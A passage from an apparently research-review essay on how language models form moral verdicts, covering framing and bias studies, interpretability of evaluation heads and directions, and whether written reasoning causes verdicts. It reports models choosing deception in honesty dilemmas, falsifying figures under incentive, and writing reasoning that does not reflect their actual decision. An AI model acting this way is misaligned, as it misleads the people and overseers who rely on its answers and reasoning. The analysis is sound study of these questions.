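Biased examples had more than three times as large an effect as before on both tests. The reasoning suggests this happened because the model inferred a rule from the examples. When they favored rich people, DeepSeek V3.2 inferred that the task gave rich people priority and chose accordingly. This is a sensible way to work out what someone wants, but it also allows three biased examples to produce a biased choice. Like Qwen3-4B when it considered the user's mood, the model may be reasoning well about a question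 other than the moral one.

To study when a verdict first appears in written reasoning, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 chains of thought from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label a chain as committing early if it leaned toward a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before considering both sides. Human raters checked 99 of the chains and agreed with Gemini's label on 87% of them.

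By this measure, 58.3% of the chains committed early (51.2% for Claude, 55.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 68.4% for QwQ-32B). Searching for verdict words near the start of the whole text would have found only 8.9%, because chains often begin by retelling the story. Claude made a strong attempt to test its own conclusion in half of its chains, DeepSeek R1 in 21.5% and QwQ-32B in 14.0%. QwQ-32B often interrupted itself with "but wait" without seriously reconsidering.

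An early verdict isn't necessarily hasty, since a careful judge may see the answer to an easy case quickly and then explain it. The figures also don't show how often a model's final verdict differed from the one it first leaned toward, or whether it had settled on an answer before it wrote anything.

Reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent when the same story came with differently arranged instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three arrangements in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and in 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, in 61.3%.

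### The label "Criminal"

A criminal past can be relevant to a moral question. If someone asks whether a thief who brings gifts to orphans is a good person, the word "thief" is evidence about how he has behaved. People disagree about whether a criminal past should affect who gets saved from a trolley, and many would say it shouldn't.

In the first of two stages of *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, about trolley cases that gradually added age, responsibility, race, gender, wealth and historical injustice. They rated 75% of Claude's responses as biased once race or gender appeared, up from 21.7% when the case mentioned only numbers. But in one example prompt, they ask the model whether a decision is biased, and they seem to count a "yes" as a biased response. If so, the ratings measure how readily a model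 objects to a decision, not how biased its own choices are.

The second stage used 50 trolley cases in which a model had to choose between a group labeled "Criminal" and another group. All six models were small and open. Two were reasoning-distilled, meaning their developer had trained them on the written reasoning of a much larger model. The table shows the average probability of choosing "Criminal".

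| | 3–4 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 7–8 billion, reasoning-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 16.4% | 95.7% |
| Llama | 87.3% | 0.8% | 58.6% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the bias and that distillation brings it back, but they define the bias in two ways. In their text, it means consistently choosing the non-criminal group, while in their table, "Criminal" is the biased answer. The table is right if the prompt asks whom to sacrifice, but if it asks whom to save, the two models they call unbiased are the biased ones. It is safer to conclude that the distilled models tended to give the opposite answer from those two.

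Distillation may not be the reason. DeepSeek built the two distilled models from a mathematics version of Qwen and from the Llama base model, not from the instruction-tuned models in the middle column. The distilled models may never have had the training that made the instruction-tuned models avoid the answer "Criminal", in which case distillation did not restore that answer.

The test also read the answer straight from the models' probabilities, without letting them reason first. For the distilled models, the researchers had to rescale the probabilities to cover only the valid answers. A reasoning model that has to answer immediately may be following a preference for a word or a position. The smallest Qwen model's 100% looks suspicious for the same reason, since it chose "Criminal" in all 50 cases and may not be using the rest of the story. Researchers could test whether the label itself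 affects the choice by swapping the order of the groups, replacing "Criminal" with a neutral label and letting the distilled models finish their reasoning.

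## What the model's internal components respond to

Swapping a label or rewording a story shows which inputs affect a verdict, but not how the model turns those inputs into a verdict. A model that calls a theft wrong may have components that respond to harm or to anything bad, or it may only have components that respond to the word "morally". When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for these components and interfere with them.

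### Reading information and changing it

The components discussed here are mostly attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and directions, which are vectors in the space of hidden states. A hidden state can point more or less strongly along a direction. Researchers often find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for one kind of text from the average for another. The weights of a linear probe also form a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by combining a few vectors from a large set. These vectors are called features, and researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

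Probes and features show what information a hidden state contains, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model's answer depends on it. Besides activation patching and steering, they can use ablation, which replaces a component's output, for example with its average over many prompts.

A model can hold information that it doesn't use for a particular answer. For instance, a hidden state may encode that a story is in the first person, because this helps the model predict the next pronoun. A probe would find that information easily, even if it had no effect on whether the model called the narrator's act wrong.

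### Three things a "moral" head could respond to

If patching one attention head changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", the head might respond to moral content, to judgments by any kind of norm, or to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues designed 227 minimal pairs to distinguish these explanations in 14 small open models.

Eighty of the pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involve a different norm:

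- prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip)
- etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party)
- aesthetics (trimming or hacking the hedges of a mansion)
- evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic)

The other 40 pairs are descriptive, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after a drought. Five annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 out of 3, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

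A head that responds to moral content should matter more for the crying child than for the tent, whether or not the prompt contains the word "morally". A head that responds to norms in general should matter equally for the child and the tent, and less for the harvest. A head that responds only to the word "morally" should matter for all three, but only when the prompt contains it.

To measure how much a head matters, the researchers ran the worse version of a pair with that head's output copied from the better version. They recorded the change e in the model's score and divided it by the changes from all heads:

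share of head h = |eₕ| / Σ |eⱼ|, with the sum running over all heads j.

Comparing the raw changes on moral pairs and descriptive control pairs would have been misleading, because the two sets also had different endings and answer words. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive pairs. The average effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times as large as on descriptive pairs, but only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words.

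### The same heads for theft, rudeness and bad luck

In each model, the researchers picked the ten heads with the largest differences between moral and control pairs in an earlier set of prompts, which gave these heads a good chance of appearing specific to morality. The table compares their combined shares on different kinds of new pairs, averaged over the 14 models. A ratio of 1 means the heads matter equally for both kinds of pair.

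| | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs ÷ other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Other norms ÷ descriptive pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Other norms ÷ good or bad events for a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The first row counts against the idea that these heads specialize in morality. The 97.5% intervals run from 0.92 to 1.07 with the word "morally" and from 0.84 to 0.96 without it. The heads also don't depend on that word, because without it their share is still four to five times that of ten random heads.

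The heads seem to take part in evaluation quite generally, not only in judging norms, and somewhat more when the phrase is about a person than a thing. The last row uses 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the heads matter as much for these pairs as for pairs about norms. Language models, not the annotators, checked the 58 pairs.

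The harm account is much harder to defend for hacked hedges and unverified statistics than for losing a raffle or being rude to a host, which a defender could call small harms. Liga and colleagues also compared the moral pairs with each of the four other norms separately, and the overall ratio stayed between 0.86 and 1.12 in all their checks.

### Removing the heads

Replacing the ten heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair when the prompt contained "morally". For pairs about other norms, it removed 28%. Doing the same to ten random heads removed about 1%.

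The effect was larger on text that the researchers hadn't written, so these heads do more than handle short, artificial phrases. ETHICS is a benchmark of everyday scenarios that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, such as "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people" and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". On 400 of these sentences, removing the ten heads reduced the gap in scores between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

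Results were less consistent when the models chose between two options labeled A and B. The median loss on moral pairs was still 24%, but the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only 6 of the 14 models. In two instruction-tuned models, the preference for the better version became stronger. Many behavioral experiments use this format, so we can't assume that the same heads produce the verdicts in those experiments.

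A single direction can also change every kind of evaluation. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the worse versions of non-moral norm pairs from the average for the better versions, then added the difference to the hidden state at the last token. In all 14 models, this made the answers to moral, other normative and descriptive prompts more favorable. Directions from the moral pairs and from the other norm pairs were also similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

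In the weighted-sum formula, this kind of steering is like adding a constant to every verdict. An irrelevant detail, such as an unpleasant story before a moral question, could have the same effect if it moved the hidden state along this direction, but the experiment included no irrelevant details.

### Features that follow a word

Sparse autoencoder features show how easily a component can seem to respond to morality. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, Liga and colleagues found 91 features that distinguished moral prompts ending in "is morally" from neutral prompts with endings such as "is typically". They then swapped the last words of the moral and neutral prompts.

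| Average activation | Ends in "typically" or similar | Ends in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prompts | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The features activated strongly on neutral content with the word "morally" but hardly at all on moral content without it. All 14 autoencoders, which came from seven of the models, gave a similar result on the new pairs. When both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Ending a phrase in "socially" instead produced about half the usual activation, and "logically" about a third.

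These features mostly detect a word in the question, although the texts that activate them could, on their own, suggest the label "moral judgment". The features therefore don't show that the model has a dedicated moral mechanism. They don't rule one out either, because the autoencoders captured very little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair and could easily have missed a feature that does respond to moral content.

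### Harm to others and harm to oneself

The models represent which norm is at stake, but this information has a small effect on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues had the models complete "[phrase] is a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to words for the norm the annotators had chosen 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated the direction that makes moral words more likely to come next. Removing this direction or replacing it with another norm's direction weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. It affected the other pairs less or not at all.

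The researchers also wrote 23 sets of twins that differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, one twin is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other is about not fastening your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the models' preference for the better version was stronger when other people would suffer. In the other 17, there was no clear difference in either direction.

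On most moral views, endangering a child is much more clearly wrong than taking the same risk yourself. A model that added up harm without checking who bears it would miss this difference, and one that checked carefully should show it nearly every time. The results fall between these two patterns, although 23 sets are too few to detect small differences in a single model. Half of the prompts also omit the word "morally" and ask only how good or bad the act is, and not wearing your own seatbelt is bad in that broader sense.

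A few hundred neurons in four Llama models come closest to responding specifically to harm. Removing them weakened moral judgments by 5 to 9% and left other judgments almost unchanged. But on the twins, removing them weakened both judgments about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to danger regardless of who faces it. They might also be responding to the topic, since both twins are about driving without a seatbelt.

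### Separate moral concerns

Haidt and others have proposed Moral Foundations Theory, the idea that morality rests on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. This conflicts with Schein and Gray's view that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for a direction for each moral concern in 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios per concern and compared them with scenarios about broken social conventions, which are a much better control than neutral text. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by concern.

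In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts about its own concern from the social-norm baseline, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers report that all 35 results exceeded 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used the layer where the separation was greatest, which makes the results look stronger. Instruction tuning strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B, so it changes representations that the base models already have.

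When the researchers added the direction for a concern to the hidden state, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire moved toward that concern roughly in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The autoencoder features they found were more specific than these directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress, which look much like the separate harm features in the weighted-sum formula.

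This evidence does not fully support the researchers' argument against a single scale of harm. A model has to represent topics to predict text, and stories about betrayal and dirt concern different topics. The model could therefore have separate directions for loyalty and sanctity even if its verdicts depended only on harm. Steering toward loyalty might also raise agreement with statements about loyalty by making the topic more prominent. A better test would steer the model toward sanctity and check whether it condemns an act more strongly while rating the act's harm the same.

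Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found distinct but partly overlapping directions for different moral concerns in three base models from the Olmo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. He trained a probe for each of six concerns, the usual five plus liberty, to distinguish sentences about that concern from matched neutral sentences. The six resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts.

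That common part could be harm, wrongness or emotional content, which Reblitz-Richardson hasn't ruled out. The directions also didn't divide into the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, one protecting individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and one binding groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). But there are only ten ways to split six directions into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and the test could not have supported the prediction at the usual threshold of 0.05. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

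Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as care and authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. If a model represented such dilemmas as the sum of their two concerns, the probe's direction should lie in the plane formed by the directions for care and authority. That plane explained 2.7 times as much of the direction's variance as the plane for a mismatched pair of concerns, but most of the variance was still unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the remainder to the conflict itself, but much of it could be noise, because each kind of dilemma had only 20 examples and each direction consists of about 2,000 numbers.

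These results are compatible with those of Liga and colleagues, because a model can represent what kind of wrong an act is and still use the same components to evaluate every kind. The probes in the Olmo models show only that the models represent the kind of wrong, since Reblitz-Richardson didn't test whether changing the directions would alter a verdict.

### Framing before and after instruction tuning

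*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, is mainly about the difference between information that can be read from a model's internals and information the model uses. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. The paper measures the model's judgment of what happened as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

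| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 92% | 97% |
| Shift toward "Yes" in the sympathetic telling | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine of framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish the two framings in both versions of the model, but only the tuned version's answer changed with the framing. Its average score was about −12 for condemning tellings, an almost certain "No", and about 0.1 for sympathetic ones, nearly even between "Yes" and "No".

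The last row helps explain the change. The judgment direction raises "Yes" relative to "No", and the framing direction is the average difference between sympathetic and condemning tellings. These directions are almost at right angles in the base model, so the framing has almost no direct effect on the answer, but they partly align in the tuned model. Ablating ten heads, mostly in the layers just before this point, reduced the tuned model's shift by 59%, while ablating ten random heads hardly changed it.

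For positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather, the cosine at layer 25 was 0.02, so the effect isn't just a response to pleasant language. The moral framing direction aligned with "Yes" and "No" and with other pairs of answer words, such as "true" and "false" or "good" and "bad", but hardly at all with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". In this model, then, the pathway's input seems to be more specific than its output.

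The versions of a story don't always contain the same moral facts, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. In one example, the narrator of the sympathetic version explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people and that he has found no other way to save them. The narrator of the condemning version is a refugee boy whose village the first narrator destroys. A careful judge might well reach a different verdict depending on which version they read, because the first gives reasons for the act and the second describes its victims.

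Another possible explanation for the base model's steady answers is that it has had little training in answering questions and may not treat "Yes" and "No" as verdicts. When Liga and colleagues asked for verdicts by having models complete a sentence, their base models did respond to moral differences. The importance of individual heads was also similar before and after tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 on the first set of moral pairs. Part of what tuning adds in Gemma may therefore be the ability to express an evaluation as an answer to a question. All ten tuned models in the framing study, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, shifted toward "Yes" in sympathetic tellings, but only Gemma-3-4B was compared with its base version.

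An earlier account of the project, *Shingeki no Features*, seems to disagree with the later one. It used 40 of the dilemmas, reported a peak probe accuracy of 80% after controlling for writing style, and found that the framing and judgment directions aligned at layer 23. The lower accuracy suggests the later probes relied partly on style. The difference in layers is minor, since the heads that contribute most are in layers 23 and 24, and their effect would appear in the hidden state soon afterwards.

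The larger discrepancy is in how much of the difference in verdicts the framing directions cause. In the earlier account, steering along the average framing direction reproduced less than 5% of the difference. In the later one, removing four framing directions eliminated most of it, even after the researchers excluded any component along the judgment direction. Both results can be true, because framing may work through several directions that vary from one dilemma to the next. Adding their average would then have little effect, even though removing all of them would have a large one.

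### Concrete harm in trolley problems

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* examines when ethics-related neurons become prominent. The researchers gave the model 54 moral prompts and used a tool that lists the most active neurons, each with an automatically generated description. Neurons with ethics-related descriptions made up about 5% of the lists for every kind of prompt. But the highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third on the list for trolley problems and ninth for other dilemmas, policy questions and role-play.

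From this pattern, the researchers conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people, not moral vocabulary, makes these neurons prominent. The evidence is correlational because they didn't change any neurons, and they acknowledge other explanations, such as overlapping words or learned caution. Trolley problems are also standard examples in writing about ethics, so neurons that respond to ethical discussion might respond to the trolley itself. Describing the same harm in an unfamiliar setting would be a simple way to test this.

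Confirming the conjecture wouldn't show that the highly ranked ethics neurons affect the verdict. Of the 31 answers to trolley problems, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended not intervening, and 11 gave no definite recommendation. Nobody has tested whether any of those answers would change without these neurons.

### Bad side effects seem more intentional

People tend to call a side effect intentional if it is bad and unintentional if it is good, even when the person who caused it cared equally little about both. This is the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Intention is supposed to be one of the inputs to the weighted sum, so if the harm in a story raises the model's estimate of intention, the features aren't independent and harm may count twice.

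In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave open models 80 short scenarios. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The table shows the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

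| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The difference was 3.15 among 22 people who judged 20 of the scenarios. The tuned Gemma-2-27B shows the effect almost twice as strongly as those people did, while the base models barely show it.

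As in the framing study, the base models' small differences may partly reflect weak question answering. A model that largely ignores the scenario when choosing numbers will rate good and bad side effects alike. Raimondi and colleagues instead conclude that models learn the bias during tuning and that it is located in particular layers. To test this in the three middle-sized models, they replaced the tuned version's entire hidden state at one layer with the base version's. At the most effective layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma.

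The result shows that the tuned model's later layers don't recreate the bias by themselves. It doesn't show that the bias sits in the patched layer. After the replacement, the later layers receive only the base model's output, so the effects of any changes that tuning made to earlier layers are also lost. Patching individual heads or single directions would help to locate the bias more precisely.

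### Harm or general evaluation

The evidence from small models supports a shared process that evaluates things as good or bad more than it supports one specific to harm. The strongest reason is that the same heads and direction affect judgments about cruelty, rudeness, ugly hedges and poor evidence. If the process is shared, the features f in the formula would include signs of anything good or bad, not just harm. Harm could still have its own features earlier in the computation, as the ones for physical suffering in Llama suggest, and these could feed into the shared process.

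That process may not be a heuristic, because careful deliberation could also end in a sum. The heuristic field requires irrelevant features to keep their full weight, but none of these experiments intervened on a pair that differed only in an irrelevant detail. The Knobe effect is evidence against one part of the hypothesis in tuned models, since it suggests that a model's estimate of one feature depends on another.

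None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and most of the experiments measured the model's answer without letting it reason first. Leading commercial models may organize moral judgment differently.

In open models, researchers could use patching to test directly whether the model fails to disregard distance when it is morally irrelevant. They could write two pairs of scenarios in which a farmer opens her sluice gate either by hand or by phone. Distance would determine what she knows in one pair and make no moral difference in the other. Researchers could then copy the output of the ten evaluation heads from the phone version of each pair into the hand version. If the verdict moved by the same amount in both pairs, those heads would be passing on the distance cue whether or not it was relevant.

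## Whether written reasoning changes the verdict or justifies it

Most experiments on models' internal components measured the answer before the model had written anything. A reasoning model may first write several pages that look like deliberation. Those pages could have led to the verdict, or they could justify one the model would have given anyway, as Haidt thought most human moral reasons do.

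### What makes reasoning count

Written reasoning counts as deliberation if changing it would change the verdict in the right way. Suppose a model concludes that stealing medicine for a dying child is justified, and one line of its reasoning reads "there is no other way to get the medicine". A researcher replaces that line with "the hospital next door gives the medicine away free" and lets the model answer again. The effect of the edit is

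effect = P("wrong" | question, edited reasoning) − P("wrong" | question, original reasoning).

If the verdict depended on that line, the effect should be clearly positive. If the researcher edits a remark about the color of the box instead, the effect should be close to zero. Both edits are necessary because some models might react to any change in their text. The words "in the right way" also exclude a model that copies its verdict from the last sentence. If someone adds "so the theft is wrong" to otherwise unchanged reasoning and the model then answers "wrong", the answer came from the added conclusion rather than from the reasons.

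Reasoning could also help without producing the verdict or defending it. Each token a model writes brings another pass through its layers, and the extra computation might improve the answer whatever the words say. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, cite evidence that models can perform better on some tasks when meaningless tokens replace their reasoning steps. The three possibilities predict different results:

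| | Edit a decisive step | Replace the reasoning with filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning produces the verdict | Verdict changes | Effect of reasoning disappears |
| Reasoning defends a fixed verdict | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
| Extra computation helps | Verdict stays | Effect of reasoning remains |

A single model could show a mixture of these, or different ones on different questions.

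Researchers have run tests like these outside ethics. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing a navigation model's written reasoning cut its score for choosing directions from 72% to 12%. The score fell by a similar amount in a second test, designed to check whether the model was only copying words such as "turn right". *Why2Speak* (2026), on models that decide whether to intervene or hold back, found that decisions depended much less on the written reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but partly because it disrupted the format the model was used to. Decisions were closer to those made with the full reasoning when the model was given the first half of it than when it was given neutral filler, so the content itself had a modest effect.

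### Choices that show before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a reasoning model's decision can be read from its hidden state just before it writes its first word. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to choose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one, which is not a moral decision. On two benchmarks, a linear probe predicted the eventual choice with a score above 0.90 for both models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

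A probe could predict a model's choice before the model has decided anything, because the request can largely determine the right choice. If a user asks for a song and the only available tool changes the volume, for example, the probe could predict the outcome by detecting that mismatch.

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, the researchers steered the models along the direction that separates tool calls from other replies. They report that this flipped 7 to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. With reasoning on and steering at its strongest, it flipped 11 to 79%. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

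The reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", the unsteered model wrote that it had no way to play music, while the steered model wrote that the user must want the volume set to 100. Two judge models compared steered and unsteered replies. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where steering switched Qwen3-4B to a tool call. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call. Steering away from tool calls more often led to long hesitation. Many choices did not change under steering. For example, GLM-Z1-9B kept 89 of 100 tool calls on the same benchmark.

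The steering continued while the model wrote, so these results don't show that the model decided early and the reasoning left that decision unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, steering toward tool calls on that benchmark flipped 62% of choices with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the reasoning had no effect on the choice, turning it on shouldn't have made the choice easier to flip. Steering may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning, although a longer text also gives steering more tokens to act on.

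Yuan and colleagues studied when models reach their answers in moral choices between honesty and deception. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. In cases where reasoning had changed a model's answer, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after every sentence and made the model answer. The models had often reached their final answer long before the reasoning ended. In many cases, the instruction to reason was enough to change the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

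Much of the later text therefore did not affect the choice. The sentences before the model settled on an answer may still have mattered, and these cases can't show how early models settle when reasoning leaves the answer unchanged.

### Reasons that fit the choice and reasons that don't

If reasoning produces a verdict, a reader who sees only the reasoning should usually be able to guess the verdict. Yuan and colleagues took a balanced sample of reasoning by Gemma 3 27B, an open model, cut off each text just before it revealed the decision, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess the decision. Gemini guessed correctly for 97% of the texts that led to honesty and 53% of those that led to deception.

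In one text, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, who find the wrapper and ask who ate it. Gemma lists advantages and drawbacks of telling the truth and of lying, and describes the conflict as one between ethical responsibility and financial necessity. It then recommends that the babysitter claim to have eaten the sandwich, though nothing before the decision clearly favors lying.

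Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive texts and only 3% of the honest ones, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. The texts are therefore more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe 53% as no better than chance. Still, about half of the deceptive choices followed reasoning that looked as if it would end in honesty. In a rougher replication with three models, raters recognized 70 to 81% of the deceptive choices, though some of those texts revealed the decision.

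*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compares models' justifications with the acts they choose. Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma. Language models then assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. They put 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where reasoning is based on abstract principles, compared with about 20% of responses from people. Some models gave these high-stage justifications for acts that the researchers associate with lower stages. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Across all the models, justifications and acts were still strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

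This mismatch is weak evidence of after-the-fact justification, because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for an act rather than the act itself. Someone could refuse to steal the drug out of respect for everyone's rights or out of fear of prison. The lofty style also doesn't show that the reasons have no effect on the choice, since two responses at the same stage can recommend opposite acts. A more direct test would be whether the principle a model states supports the act it chooses.

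Reasoning that supports a verdict is weak evidence that it produced the verdict, because a model defending a fixed verdict would also cite reasons that support it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026), a study of health care decisions, found that some models attributed responsibility but then chose to decide at random. In their reasoning, two DeepSeek models and Claude Haiku acknowledged the responsibility and defended the random choice as fair. The researchers interpret this as a reasoned position rather than a reflex from training, but a model justifying a reflex could have written the same text.

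### Reasoning before the answer and after it

When a model has to answer first and explain afterwards, its explanation can't have produced the answer. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared this order with reasoning first. They gave dozens of models, none of them current, 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that can save only one of two groups. In the 320 dilemmas where the groups differed in size, models saved the larger group 79.2% of the time when they reasoned first and 64.1% when they answered first.

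Models also gave different reasons before answering than after. A judge model classified the reasons as concerning outcomes, such as the number of lives, or duties, such as fairness. On a scale from −1 (only duties) to +1 (only outcomes), reasoning before the answer averaged 0.05 and explanations after it averaged 0.23. When models reasoned first, they gave more duty-based reasons but also saved more people. One explanation is that the duty category includes the idea that all lives have equal value, and models that cited this idea more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

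Reasons given before the answer predicted choices better than reasons given after it. Samway and colleagues suggest that the earlier reasons reflect the decision more faithfully, though they don't claim to have shown causation. Across models, those that talk more about the number of lives tend to save more lives. This correlation doesn't show that a particular model would have chosen differently without those reasons.

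The 15-point difference in choices is better evidence that writing the reasons first matters, because the same models answered in both orders. But the experiment had no condition in which models wrote filler text before choosing, so the difference could come from the reasons or from the extra computation involved in writing them.

### Equal length, different content

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses scenarios with an incentive to break a rule. In one, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. An average below 30 minutes would earn a bonus that covers three jobs, including hers. She can report 38 minutes, adjust some entries to get 29, or ask for an extension. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it played Dana and had to answer at once, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 tries.

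Two of five small open models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, acted against their own judgment measurably more when the scenarios included an incentive. Reblitz-Richardson tested both on scenarios where the incentive had had this effect. Before it had to answer, the model was given up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation without evaluating it. The table shows how much reasoning changed the probability of breaking the rule.

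| | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning finished within the limit | 8% | 90% |
| Change compared with restating | −0.077 | −0.350 |
| Change compared with a restatement cut short | −0.112 | −0.320 |
| Change compared with restating, incentive removed | −0.052 | −0.208 |

Based on the published ratios, the probability of rule-breaking fell from about 0.50 to 0.15 in Llama-3.1 and from about 0.28 to 0.20 in OLMo-3. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because OLMo-3 usually had to answer before it finished reasoning. In each model, reasoning reduced rule-breaking by about the same proportion with and without the bonus, so it seems to discourage rule-breaking in general, not just counteract the bonus's effect.

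Part of the effect came from naming the norm. When OLMo-3's restatement opened with a sentence stating the norm at stake, the probability of breaking that norm fell by 0.025, even without any reasoning. This is about a third of the full effect, though the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%. A word such as "honesty" could work as a cue. Reblitz-Richardson ran this condition only on OLMo-3, so the share in Llama-3.1 is unknown.

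Both texts had the same limit, so extra computation alone can't easily explain the results. But the instructions also differed, and an instruction to think about the stakes might change the answer by itself, as the instruction to reason did in the honesty dilemmas. Keeping that instruction while replacing the model's reasoning with a restatement would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the reasoning.

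Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash and models in the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families more honest. Rewording the question, sampling another reply or adding noise to the hidden states flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones. The researchers propose an explanation in which the arguments matter less: deceptive answers are unstable, so the changes in hidden state that come with writing tend to move the model toward honesty.

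Some of this asymmetry would arise in any model that is usually honest. When the models answered at once, honesty was the more probable choice about 80% of the time. If a disturbance made a model draw a new answer with an 80% chance of honesty, 80% of its deceptive answers would flip, but only 20% of its honest ones. The theory also doesn't explain why thinking about the stakes did more than restating the situation, since both involve writing a long text.

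In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, answer 100 moral questions. The models answered either freely or in four set steps, and they could either use any ethical theories or were restricted to one. The table shows how often their answers matched the benchmark labels.

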